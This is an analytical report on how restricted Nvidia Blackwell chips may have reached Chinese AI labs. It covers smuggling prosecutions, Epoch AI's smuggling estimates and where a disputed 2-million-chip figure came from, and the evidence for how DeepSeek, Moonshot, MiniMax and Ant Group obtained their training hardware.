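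Shuoyao probably didn't invent the rack it listed, because Gigabyte's records tie the serial numbers to real machines that Gigabyte shipped to Malaysia. It is still unknown who moved the rack. Alice Huang and Megaspeed have links to the site, but there is no other public evidence that either was involved. No prosecutor has announced charges over it.

The records also weaken Jensen Huang's past argument that these systems are too big to smuggle. A GB300 rack is about two meters tall and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms. A freight company can move a crate that size without much difficulty, though the rack would be hard to hide from anyone who opened it. Shipping through a third country may matter more than the weight, because the rack could travel most of the way legally.

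There was probably more equipment at the site than this one rack. At DePue's price of $70,000 per GPU, a rack of 72 costs about $5 million, well below the $14 million that Shuoyao borrowed. Reuters separately found Chinese central bank records showing that companies linked to Alice Huang had used up to $270 million of AI computing equipment to raise money. Many of the records listed the same data center. If all the equipment were Blackwell, $270 million would buy about 3,900 GPUs, enough for any one of the runs in DePue's study by the best estimates. The reported records identify only a small part of the equipment as Blackwell, so the true number could be much lower.

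### Smaller cases

Most of the smaller cases are still at the stage of charges, and many involve chips too old to explain the Blackwell fingerprints:

| Case | Chips allegedly involved | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hao Global, United States | 1,776 H100s | Plea deal; Epoch AI believes the chips reached China |
| Florida case, United States | 400 A100s exported; H100s and H200s stopped on the way | Four people charged |
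| Thailand route, United States | Millions of dollars' worth, models unclear | Three people charged |
| California case, United States | $300 million of AI servers, models unclear | One man charged, October 2026 |
| Aperia, Singapore | About 10,000 H100s | Chief executive has pleaded not guilty |
| 917 servers, Singapore | May contain Nvidia chips | Chinese national charged |
| B300 case, Taiwan | B300s, number unclear | Nine people indicted |

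The Hao Global and Aperia chip counts come from Epoch AI. The U.S. Department of Justice announced the Florida charges in *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*. In the department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, prosecutors allege that three people tried to buy chips from a California hardware company and ship them to China through Thailand. Constantin reports the $300 million case.

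Aperia was one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in Southeast Asia, which makes it more important than its 10,000 chips alone would. Prosecutors accuse its chief executive of running a smuggling operation. If they are right, Nvidia's vetting of partners failed at least once.

The case over 917 servers could be similar in size. If each server held eight GPUs, there would be about 7,300 in total. But Tom's Hardware reports only that the servers may contain Nvidia accelerators, so it is too early to assume that the chips are Blackwells, or even that they are restricted.

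The Taiwanese case involves Blackwell chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*, prosecutors described a five-part strategy for getting around customs controls. Between this case, the B200s in the Supermicro indictment and the racks in Shanghai, separate investigations have now found evidence of both kinds of Blackwell machine going to China: eight-GPU servers and systems built around Nvidia's Grace processor.

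Customs seizures show more directly how chips are transported, but often not where they are going. On 15 October 2026, officers at Kuala Lumpur's international airport found 30 servers with advanced AI chips, worth about $12.1 million, in a warehouse in the free trade zone. The servers had arrived from one Asian country and were about to leave for another. Officers there had found 72 servers in June. *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that officials suspect a single network was behind five cases that year, with goods worth more than 100 million ringgit in total. Officials had made no arrests by 28 October.

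Malaysian officials have not named the chips, the buyer or the destination of the October shipment, so it may not have been going to China. The officials' valuation comes to about $400,000 per server, or about $50,000 per GPU if each server has eight. That is more than an H100 normally costs and plausible for a B200, but the valuation could be wrong, and the servers could contain other expensive parts.

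*Covert Compute*, a September 2026 report by C4ADS, draws on public records to describe three pathways. One is the shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth about $13.4 million. In another, Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. They bought the chips as part of larger contracts with little-known suppliers. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and defense industry.

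The third pathway is through companies whose real owners are hard to identify, such as Megaspeed. C4ADS found a network of owners who may have ties to China. Such ties would matter legally under the headquarters rule even if Megaspeed never sent a chip to China.

The first two pathways total about $15 million, while prosecutors in the Supermicro case say $510 million of servers went to China in about three weeks. C4ADS counted only chips named in public documents and says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

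## How many chips reached China through hidden buyers?

Several hundred thousand chips probably reached China through hidden buyers by the end of 2025. The most detailed public estimate, from Epoch AI's April 2026 report on smuggling, is about 466,000 chips, or 660,000 H100e, and the true number could easily be half or twice that. Press coverage of DePue's findings attributed an estimate of roughly 2 million chips to Epoch AI, but that is far above the range Epoch AI published, and the figure's origin is unknown.

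### Where could the 2 million have come from?

Epoch AI estimates that the true number is 90% likely to be between 211,000 and 1.09 million chips. Two million is nearly twice the top of that range. It is also too high if the unit was H100 equivalents (H100e), for which the range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

At about $31,000 each, the average in the Supermicro case, two million chips would cost $62 billion, about 25 times the value of the scheme prosecutors allege in that case. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, written before the April report, said smuggling was unlikely to add up to the "millions of chips" China would need to substantially close the gap with the largest US cloud companies.

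Epoch AI does not appear to have raised its estimate since April. The April report is the latest one with a smuggling total in *Geopolitics of AI*, a list of Epoch AI's publications that runs to November 2026. For the total to reach 2 million, smugglers would have had to move another 1.5 million chips in 2026, more than five times the estimate for 2025.

The same list does include a newer database, the AI Chip Imports explorer, which Epoch AI released in October and updated on 12 November, the day DePue published. It uses customs and production data to estimate how many AI chips ended up in each country. A journalist looking for figures on both Malaysia and China might well have looked there, which could also explain the figure of 275,000 for Malaysia. The database could contain a newer smuggling estimate, but Epoch AI mentions only national shares in its description. According to that description,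 about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips that China made itself.

That suggests a simpler explanation, that someone mistook China's total computing power for the smuggled part. Epoch AI says 660,000 H100e would be roughly a third of China's total, which puts the total at about 2 million. Another comparison in the report gives a similar total. The alleged smuggling cases add up to 282,000 H100e, which Epoch AI calls about a quarter of what China imported legally or made itself. The legal and domestic part is therefore about 1.1 million, and adding 660,000 gives about 1.8 million.

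Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that on 30 April the group added smuggled Nvidia chips to its data on who owns the world's AI chips. Since then, its total for China has combined smuggled chips with legal and domestic ones.

The third candidate is Huawei's alleged use of hidden buyers to order from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. In 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported, citing government officials, that TSMC had made more than 2 million dies, the pieces of silicon that hold a chip's circuits, for Huawei's Ascend AI processors. US rules bar TSMC from making such dies for Huawei, which allegedly ordered them through shell companies. This case matches both the number and the description of concealed buyers. Analysts often count Huawei's output in dies, as *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* by SemiAnalysis does, so a reader could easily mistake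 dies for finished chips. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two dies, so 2 million would make only about 1 million of those processors. None of them would be Nvidia chips, so they could not have produced a Blackwell fingerprint.

A mix-up with China's total seems the most likely explanation, because it fits both the number and the credit to Epoch AI. The Huawei explanation fits the wording better but doesn't fit the credit. No direct evidence supports either explanation, so the 2 million figure should not be used as an estimate of smuggled Nvidia chips.

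### Counting from the export side

Epoch AI estimates smuggling in two ways and combines the results. One estimate starts from chips that left the legal supply chain (diversion), and the other from chips on sale in China (resale). Since nearly every smuggled chip has to pass through both stages, the two estimates should roughly agree.

Both use Monte Carlo simulation. For each uncertain quantity, such as the share of smuggling that investigators have found, a computer picks a random value from a range that Epoch AI considers plausible. It then calculates a total and repeats the process many times. The median is the middle total, and the 90% interval comes from the spread of the totals.

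To estimate diversion, Epoch AI first compiled public allegations from 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. These allegations cover about 157,000 chips, equivalent to about 282,000 H100s in computing power. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for almost 90% of that computing power.

The list could be too long, because some allegations may be false or exaggerated. It is also probably too short, because nobody has caught every smuggler. Leaving out some details, Epoch AI's correction is:

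smuggled computing power ≈ alleged computing power × accuracy of the allegations ÷ share of smuggling detected

Epoch AI's median for accuracy is 80%. The result then depends mostly on the detection rate:

| Share of smuggling detected | Calculation | Estimated total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 282,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.8 | 282,000 H100e |
| 25% | 282,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 | About 900,000 H100e |
| 10% | 282,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.1 | About 2.3 million H100e |

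By this arithmetic, a total of 2 million H100e would mean that journalists and investigators had found only about one smuggled chip in nine.

Nobody can directly measure how much chip smuggling authorities detect. Epoch AI uses a median estimate of about 25%, influenced by estimates that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. It argues that chip smuggling is more like tax evasion and fraud than drug smuggling, because catching one repeat offender can reveal years of earlier deals. The Supermicro case fits that argument, since one investigation led to allegations about two years of orders.

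The comparison is still loose because the tax and fraud rates describe many offenders, while two cases dominate the list of chip allegations. Large schemes are probably easier to notice than small ones, so investigators may have found more than a quarter of the chips even if they have found fewer than a quarter of the smugglers. But cases can take a long time to become public, so some schemes from 2025 may already be under investigation without appearing on the list.

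The 25% row gives about 900,000 H100e, but Epoch AI's median estimate for diversion is about 530,000, mainly because Epoch AI doesn't count the two largest cases in full. It assumes that 50% to 100% of the alleged Supermicro servers and 0% to 100% of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips reached China.

Taking the middle of each range changes the starting figure:

| Case | Alleged, H100e | Middle of the assumed range, H100e |
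| --- | --- | --- |
| Supermicro | 141,000 | 106,000 |
| Megaspeed | 111,000 | 56,000 |
| All others | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Total | 282,000 | 192,000 |

With 192,000 instead of 282,000, the same formula gives about 610,000 H100e at 25% detection. This accounts for most of the difference.

The rest may come from the detection rate. Epoch AI gives its range as 10% to 80% in the main text but 10% to 60% in a note. The geometric midpoint of the wider range is about 28%, and using that instead of 25% gives about 540,000, which is very close to the published median. The simulation may therefore have used the wider range. Epoch AI could also have discounted some of the smaller cases, which would have a similar effect.

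The formula makes the total very sensitive to any single large case. At 80% accuracy and 25% detection, each alleged chip adds 3.2 chips to the estimate. If Megaspeed's missing chips, equivalent to 111,000 H100s, are counted as having gone to China, the total therefore rises by about 355,000 H100e.

Epoch AI's list also predates the allegation, cited by Grunewald, that Alice Huang helped move about 240,000 banned chips into China. If that is true and those chips aren't already on the list, the known allegations total nearly 400,000 chips. That would be close to Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling, detected or not, which would suggest that the median is too low. But some of these chips may be the same ones that Megaspeed bought, and others may have moved after 2025.

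### Counting from the Chinese market

For the resale estimate, Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. It took this method from Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, who used it for an earlier estimate at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank.

For 2024, Epoch AI assumes that there were between 38 and 150 sellers, in line with the 70 to 100 that newspapers counted that year, and that each sold between 204 and 12,000 chips. The middles of these ranges, again measured in ratios, are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips per seller, which gives a total of 120,000 chips. Epoch AI also thinks about 18% of smuggled chips never go through such sellers, which raises the total to about 146,000.

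This simple estimate is probably too low, because a few very large sellers can account for much of the market. If sales follow a lognormal distribution, which is often used for quantities with a few very large values, the range of 204 to 12,000 implies an average of about 2,700 chips per seller, well above the middle value of 1,600. That average gives a total of almost 250,000 chips. Epoch AI's published figure for 2024, which also accounts for the diversion evidence, is 169,000.

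Epoch AI also assumed that the sellers' results are partly linked. Each seller gets its own sales figure, but all of them share a random factor, so when one seller's figure is high, the others tend to be high too. If the model instead applied a single figure to every seller, the total could vary almost sixtyfold from that choice alone. With fully separate figures, the high and low ones would mostly cancel out, making the range unrealistically narrow.

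Epoch AI had fewer press reports to use for 2025, so it widened the range to between 20 and 200 sellers. It also allowed for much larger sellers between April and July, while the US was blocking sales of the H20, to include businesses as large as Gate of the Era, the distributor that reportedly sold nearly $400 million of servers. In that period, a simulated seller could move chips at a rate of 40,000 a year or, very rarely, more.

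These assumptions give a median of about 700,000 H100e for 2024 and 2025 together, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The evidence for the assumptions is thin. Reporters counted shops that claimed to sell restricted chips. Some of these shops may have had no stock or offered the same chips as other shops, and others may have sold far more than they told a journalist.

### Why the combined figure is so high

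Epoch AI averages the two estimates, giving more weight to diversion because it relies more on specific quantities from indictments. The combined median is 660,000, although this weighting and the separate medians of 530,000 for diversion and 700,000 for the other estimate would suggest a result somewhat below the midpoint of 615,000.

This is because Epoch AI averages the simulated results before taking the median. In both estimates, the high results are much further from the middle than the low ones. Suppose each estimate were equally likely to be 300,000, 500,000 or 1.2 million. Each would have a median of 500,000. But the average of the two would be at least 750,000 whenever either one was 1.2 million. That is true of five of the nine possible pairs, so the median of the averages would be 750,000.

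Epoch AI doesn't state the weights, but they can be worked out approximately. If both estimates are lognormal and independent, giving the diversion estimate 60% of the weight produces a median of about 660,000 and a 90% interval of about 290,000 to 1.5 million, almost exactly what Epoch AI published.

Averaging the two estimates also makes the result look more certain. The top of the combined interval is 1.6 million H100e, compared with 2.3 million for resale alone, because a high value from one estimate is usually averaged with a lower value from the other. That is reasonable if the errors in the two estimates are unrelated, but they may be partly related. Epoch AI notes that some of the chips the Financial Times found on sale in 2025 may have come from the Supermicro scheme, so the same chips could support both estimates. The true uncertainty is therefore probably wider than the published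 interval. A total of 2 million H100e is possible, since it is within the range for resale alone, but Epoch AI's combined estimate gives only about a 5% chance that the total is above 1.6 million.

The lower end is uncertain too. Epoch AI calls it "almost certain" that smugglers moved more than 300,000 H100e into China. That is a little too strong, since its combined interval starts at 290,000 and its interval for diversion alone starts at 180,000.

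### How do other estimates compare?

Grunewald and Fist's estimate for CNAS was about 140,000 chips in 2024, with a 90% interval of 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at ChinaTalk, a publication about Chinese technology and policy, used their result as a starting point for 2025. Epoch AI compares both with its own estimates, with small differences from rounding:

| Period | Estimate | Chips (90% interval) | H100e (90% interval) |
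| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| 2024 | Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| Both years | CNAS and ChinaTalk | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
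| Both years | Epoch AI | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

The yearly medians don't add up exactly to the two-year medians, for the same reason that the combined median is higher than expected.

Epoch AI's total is 23% higher than the other total in chips but 47% higher in computing power. The gap in computing power is larger because Epoch AI assumes smugglers moved newer chips. For 2024, it assumes about 83% were Hoppers, against about 67% in the CNAS estimate, with older A100s making up the rest. For 2025, it assumes about half were Blackwells (B200s or B300s), a higher share than ChinaTalk assumes. The Supermicro indictment supports a high share of Blackwells, as does the Financial Times' finding that the B200 was the most sought-after chip on the Chinese black market.

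The three groups reached similar estimates, but not independently. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI used the CNAS method for half of its model. If the CNAS assumptions about sellers are wrong, all three estimates will be wrong in the same direction. Epoch AI's diversion estimate adds the most new evidence.

Malaysian trade data allow a rough check of Epoch AI's median estimate. Juniewicz found a $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian records. If the whole gap consisted of smuggled chips, they would amount to about 130,000 to 180,000 H100e, or a fifth to just over a quarter of Epoch AI's median. That share is plausible for one of several countries on the smuggling routes, but much of the gap could have lawful causes.

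A more recent estimate suggests a higher total. In *No Red Flags*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say their data show that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100 and 2 kilowatts per B200, including cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.1 million chips if all were H100s, or 750,000 if all were B200s. The number would be higher if the 1.5 gigawatts doesn't include cooling.

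This is roughly twice Epoch AI's median, though still inside its interval for chips. Timing may explain part of the difference, because the SemiAnalysis article appeared in December 2026 and Epoch AI's estimate runs only to the end of 2025. Even so, 2 million chips would need between 2.8 and 4 gigawatts, about two to three times as much.

### Smuggled and rented chips together

Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Grunewald, the co-author of the CNAS estimate, wrote in November 2026 that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together "probably make up almost half" of China's AI computing power.

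This is plausible given the other estimates. Epoch AI's figures imply that about 2 million H100e are inside China, 660,000 of them smuggled. If Chinese companies also rented 440,000 to 580,000 H100e abroad, smuggled and rented chips would make up 45% to 48% of the combined total. Tencent's lease from Oracle alone could supply 250,000 H100e if its 100,000 chips are B200s.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the total at about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. It includes rented chips, which probably explains much of the difference from Epoch AI's 2 million. If 452,000 of the 2.8 million were smuggled, Chinese companies would have to rent between 800,000 and 900,000 for Grunewald to be right. That is a lot, but ChinaTalk says domestic production and rented chips supply most of China's computing power.

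Grunewald's figure helps show how much China depends on restricted chips, but it is a poor guide to how much of that access was illegal, because renting chips from a non-Chinese owner was generally lawful when he wrote it.

### What does Nvidia say?

For years, Nvidia said it had no evidence of smuggling. Grunewald cites Jensen Huang saying this in May 2025, the month after the B200 shipments in the Supermicro case allegedly began. In December 2025, The Information reported that DeepSeek had used thousands of smuggled chips. Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence of this and that such smuggling "seems far-fetched", according to China Money Network.

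Huang changed his position at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, testifying that he now believes computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled, PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Euronews' *Are Nvidia's AI chips still reaching China?* (2026) calls this an admission. His testimony brings Nvidia closer to the outside researchers on whether smuggling happens, but it doesn't establish how many chips are involved.

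Nvidia's most specific claim that bears on the total is that it found substantially all of Megaspeed's chips. If that is right, Epoch AI should count close to zero chips from that case. The simplified formula, using the middle of Epoch AI's range for Supermicro and a 25% detection rate, would then give a total of about 435,000 H100e. If investigators had also found every smuggling scheme, the total would be only about 110,000 H100e. Even under that assumption, which is very favorable to Nvidia, there would be more than enough computing power for all five training runs in DePue's study.

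### How many of the chips were Blackwells?

A large total is relevant to DePue's findings only if it includes Blackwell chips. Epoch AI estimates a total of 280,000 chips for 2025, of which about half, or roughly 140,000, are Blackwells (B200s or B300s). At the low end of Epoch's interval, the same share would be about 55,000 Blackwells.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M3 are the two runs that match the B200 or B300. Even the low figure is more than 25 times what they needed together, by DePue's best estimates. These chips would also have reached China by the end of 2025, before the point when DeepSeek must have had access to Blackwells.

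The estimate is much less informative about the other three runs, which match the GB200 or GB300. Epoch AI's discussion of smuggled Blackwells covers B200s and B300s, as does most of the evidence from court cases. By DePue's best estimate, the GPUs for Kimi K3 alone would fill 28 to 42 of the 72-GPU racks. The Shanghai loan records suggest that at least one such rack reached China, but nobody has published an estimate of how many others did.

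## Which route did each of the four labs use?

Public evidence does not establish how any of the four labs got its Blackwell chips. Smuggling is the best-supported explanation for DeepSeek, but most of the evidence comes from unnamed sources. Moonshot probably used chips abroad and may also have had some in China. For MiniMax and Ant Group, there is little evidence beyond the fingerprints.

### DeepSeek

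The main allegation against DeepSeek came in December 2025, four months before it released its V4 models. The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* cited unnamed sources who said the company was developing a model on smuggled chips. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) summarizes the alleged method, in which data centers in countries where the chips were legal installed them, companies that develop server equipment inspected them, and the equipment was then dismantled and shipped to China.

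If this is true, the inspectors saw real, working servers. The smugglers would have needed replicas like those in the Supermicro case only if someone came back to check.

A second allegation followed on 24 February 2026. TBPN Digest's *Deepseek's next model reportedly trained on banned Nvidia Blackwell GPUs* (2026) summarizes a Reuters report in which a senior US official said DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell. DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment on the December report, according to China Money Network, and Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such smuggling.

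DePue's findings support the part of these allegations that can be tested using model weights. Both V4 models match Blackwell, as the sources had said they would. China Money Network says The Information's report involved thousands of chips, and DePue's best estimates for the two V4 runs total 3,000 to 4,000. This makes the sources more credible, but they could have known which chips DeepSeek's engineers were using without knowing how the chips got there.

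In November 2025, the Financial Times described DeepSeek as an exception, with enough Nvidia chips to keep training at home, which also points toward China. If DeepSeek trained V4 at home too, its Blackwells were in China. But the summaries of that report don't mention Blackwell, and DeepSeek could have started renting chips abroad soon afterward.

Since the two V4 models match different kinds of Blackwell machine, the smuggling allegation could be true of one model and not the other.

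DeepSeek may also have done part of the training on Chinese chips. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* notes that many reports have described DeepSeek training on Huawei's Ascend chips, though DeepSeek has not said so in its technical reports. If it used them for much of V4's training, it needed fewer Blackwells than DePue estimates.

Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reports that a US government panel approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, but that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The panel's approval is little evidence of which route DeepSeek might have used to get Blackwell chips, because the government can list a company for many reasons.

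### Moonshot AI

The most specific claim about Moonshot comes from Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. On 22 July 2026, about a week after Kimi K3 came out, he wrote on X that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", probably to train its models. Moonshot and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026).

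In *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, Ferreira (2026) interprets these two separate claims to mean that Moonshot both bought some Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds. Kratsios said Moonshot had broken US export rules. Buying the servers would normally involve a violation, whether Moonshot kept them in China or abroad, because the seller needed a license. Using GB300s in Thailand could have been legal if a non-Chinese company owned them.

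Kratsios cited US intelligence sources, according to *Забороненічіпи Nvidia стоять за найпотужнішими моделями штучного інтелекту в Китаї* (Sizov, 2026), but the intelligence is not public. His claim gained support in November, when DePue found that K3's weights match a GB200 or GB300. If they had matched a B200, Kratsios would probably have been wrong about how Moonshot trained K3. As with DeepSeek, the match supports the claim about the type of chip but not the claim about Thailand.

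Later reports show Moonshot looking for more chips, mostly abroad:

- In late July, Chen (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*, reported that it wanted additional Blackwell access for a much larger model.
- In early November, Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, reported that it was looking for remote access in Europe.
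- Later that month it dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell access in Indonesia because of the new US rule on renting, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

The Indonesian deal was large enough for serious training. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) gives a market rental price of $7.72 per hour for a B300 at the end of October. At that price, $150 million would rent about 2,200 GPUs for a year, which is within DePue's best estimate for K3.

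All of these reports came out after K3 did, so they can't show where Moonshot trained it. The same Business Times article gives better evidence of how much computing power Moonshot already had abroad. People familiar with the matter said the company expected the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost that computing power. If the pace of releases depended only on computing power, at least half of Moonshot's would have been abroad. Other things also affect the pace, but a company that did nearly all its training in China would have little reason to expect such a long delay.

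### The Moonshot filings

On 10 November 2026, Bloomberg reported on Chinese financing documents that describe Moonshot renting Blackwell servers inside China. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) summarizes them. Moonshot allegedly signed a deal in August to rent 32 Supermicro servers with B300 chips in Qingyang, a computing hub in western China, for 432 million yuan (about $65 million).

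The servers belong to Lingmeixin, a Beijing company whose website presents it as a DJI drone distributor. Lingmeixin borrowed 200 million yuan (about $30 million) from Beijing Zhongguancun Bank to buy them, using the servers and the Moonshot contract as security. It bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks and had recently moved into AI. It is unclear where that company got the servers, and Bloomberg could not confirm whether anyone had a US export license.

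Moonshot disputes the documents, saying it has no business relationship with the servers' owner and did not take part in or approve the financing. Nvidia said the companies involved were not its customers, and Supermicro said it did no business with them.

Loan documents are usually better evidence than an anonymous quote, because a bank with money at stake has a reason to check them. But Lingmeixin also had a reason to exaggerate, since a contract with a well-known AI company would help it get a loan. After Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot. Someone may have removed the name because the claim was false, or because it was true but embarrassing.

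Moonshot's specific denials also don't rule out a middleman. If another company leased the servers from Lingmeixin and let Moonshot use them, Moonshot could truthfully say it had no relationship with Lingmeixin. There is no public evidence that this happened.

The price is also strange, because the rent is about $2 million per server while the loan is about $940,000 per server. Bloomberg estimated that the rent was about four and a half times the going US rate. Moonshot would have paid that much only if it needed the servers badly, perhaps because it couldn't get enough capacity abroad or wanted chips close to its Chinese users.

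Even if the documents are accurate, K3's training can't have started on these servers. The deal came after K3's release, the B300 has 148 cores while K3's fingerprint shows 152, and 32 servers normally hold only 256 GPUs. The servers also came too late for Kimi K2.7-Code, an earlier Moonshot model, a small part of which matches the B200 or B300. Moonshot could have used them to serve customers or to train K3.1-Pro further, which wouldn't change its fingerprint.

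### Renting inside China

The filings suggest a third possibility besides the two usual explanations, in which a lab rents chips that a hidden buyer has already brought into China.

Who owns the chips and where they are located are separate questions, but coverage of DePue's findings tends to treat them as a single choice, "rented or smuggled."

| | Chips outside China | Chips inside China |
| --- | --- | --- |
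| The lab rents them | Generally legal before November 2026 if the owner wasn't Chinese | Someone almost certainly broke US rules to import them |
| The lab or its subsidiary owns them | The seller needed a US license | Someone almost certainly broke US rules to import them |

A lab that rents servers inside China avoids dealing with smugglers and doesn't have to raise $140 million to buy a cluster. It still takes some legal risk, because US rules prohibit using a controlled item if the user knows it was exported illegally. A lab is harder to accuse of knowing this if it never asks where its provider got the servers.

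A lab could truthfully say "we rent our computing power" or "we have never imported a restricted chip" whether it used chips in Thailand or in Qingyang, so neither statement would show which route it took.

The same supplier might offer both routes. Grunewald cites a report in The Information that Megaspeed either rented its chips to Chinese customers from data centers in Southeast Asia or shipped them into China. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

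### MiniMax

MiniMax-M3 matches the B200 or B300, but little is publicly known about where its chips were. DePue names only DeepSeek and Moonshot as labs that officials and journalists had already accused of using Blackwell. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* covers MiniMax and finds that Chinese labs still rely on Nvidia. However, job ads for engineers who know Nvidia's software don't show where the chips are.

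M3 was the smallest of the five runs, so MiniMax had more options than the others. DePue's best estimate of 500 to 600 GPUs would fill 63 to 75 servers. At the Chinese resale prices the Financial Times reported in 2025, the servers would cost about $26 million to $37 million. Renting that many GPUs for three months at $7.72 per GPU-hour would cost about $8 million to $10 million. Either is plausible for a company that trains large models. Renting would be cheaper for one model, but buying might make sense if MiniMax expected to use the servers for years.

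### Ant Group

There is no specific public account of a supplier or location for Ant Group either. Ling-3.1-flash matches the GB200 or GB300. DePue's best estimate of 1,100 to 1,650 GPUs would take up 16 to 23 full racks.

Ant may not have needed foreign chips for all its work. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* says Ant had trained foundation models on Chinese hardware. This makes it more likely that Ant used a mixture of chips, but it doesn't explain how Ant got any Blackwells.

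One unconfirmed lead is that Ant may have got Blackwells through Alibaba, which owns about a third of Ant and rented servers from Megaspeed. But the newest Alibaba models that DePue could read match Hopper chips, so there is no sign that Alibaba had Blackwells to spare.

The timing of Ant's training slightly favors renting. Ant probably started in the summer of 2026. BIS's May guidance had by then made it harder to buy chips through a foreign subsidiary, but renting them was still generally legal. Ant could also have used chips that someone bought or smuggled earlier.

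### Can the fingerprint tell the routes apart?

The fingerprint can't identify a supplier, but it can rule some out. A B200 cluster couldn't have produced K3's starting weights, for example, wherever it was. Here is how the best-documented supplies compare with the models:

| Supply | Chips | Models with the same chip type | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aolani, Malaysia | About 36,000, probably GB200 | V4-Pro, K3, Ling-3.1 | Still a plan in March 2026, and meant for ByteDance |
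| Thailand, as alleged by Kratsios | GB300, number unknown | V4-Pro, K3, Ling-3.1 | Evidence not public; the claim concerns only Moonshot |
| Nscale, Norway | 2,304 B200 | V4-Flash, M3 | The customer was a ByteDance subsidiary |
| Supermicro case | Perhaps 20,000–40,000 B200 | V4-Flash, M3 | No known link to either lab |
| Qingyang | 256 B300 | V4-Flash, M3 | Lease began after both models came out |
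| Shanghai | One GB300 rack and one GB200 server identified | V4-Pro, K3, Ling-3.1 | Far too few chips identified |

The Supermicro range follows from Epoch AI's assumptions that half the chips were B200s and that 50% to 100% of the servers reached China.

The size of the runs also doesn't show which route each lab used, because a supplier on either route could have served these labs with a small part of its stock. The planned Malaysian cluster alone would have about four to five times as many GPUs as DePue's best estimates for all five runs combined. The B200s in the Supermicro case would be enough for V4-Flash and M3 at least nine times over.

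The timing makes Aolani's Malaysian cluster an unlikely source of Blackwells for DeepSeek's V4-Pro. DeepSeek needed the chips by about January or February 2026, when Aolani was still operating far less hardware than it planned for the cluster. The cluster could more easily have been ready in time for Ant's Ling-3.1-flash, but there is no evidence that Ant had access to it.

### Do the GB200 and GB300 matches favor renting?

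The chip types probably favor supply through foreign operators over smuggling, but only slightly. Four of the six models match the GB200 or GB300. Most known smuggling cases through 2025 involve eight-GPU servers, while foreign operators have planned or agreed to supply thousands of GB-type chips to Chinese customers.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that half the Blackwells that Chinese companies rented abroad were GB types, but only a tenth of those in China were. A GB fingerprint would then be five times as likely if a lab had rented abroad as if it had used chips in China. If the two routes had seemed equally likely beforehand, the fingerprint would raise the chance that the lab had rented abroad to 83%. If a quarter of the Blackwells in China were GB types, the chance would be only 67%.

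Nobody has published good figures for these shares, and the smuggling cases are a poor guide because they are old. The largest shipments prosecutors describe in the Supermicro case were in April and May 2025, before the first GB300 racks reached customers. Smugglers may have moved many GB systems undetected since then. In late 2025, Gigabyte shipped the equipment listed in the Shanghai records, so smugglers were able to get GB-type machines within months.

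The weight of the racks isn't a strong argument for renting either. A 72-GPU rack contains 18 removable compute trays with four GPUs each, so smugglers could take it apart and ship the trays separately. This would fit the dismantling The Information's sources described in the DeepSeek case.

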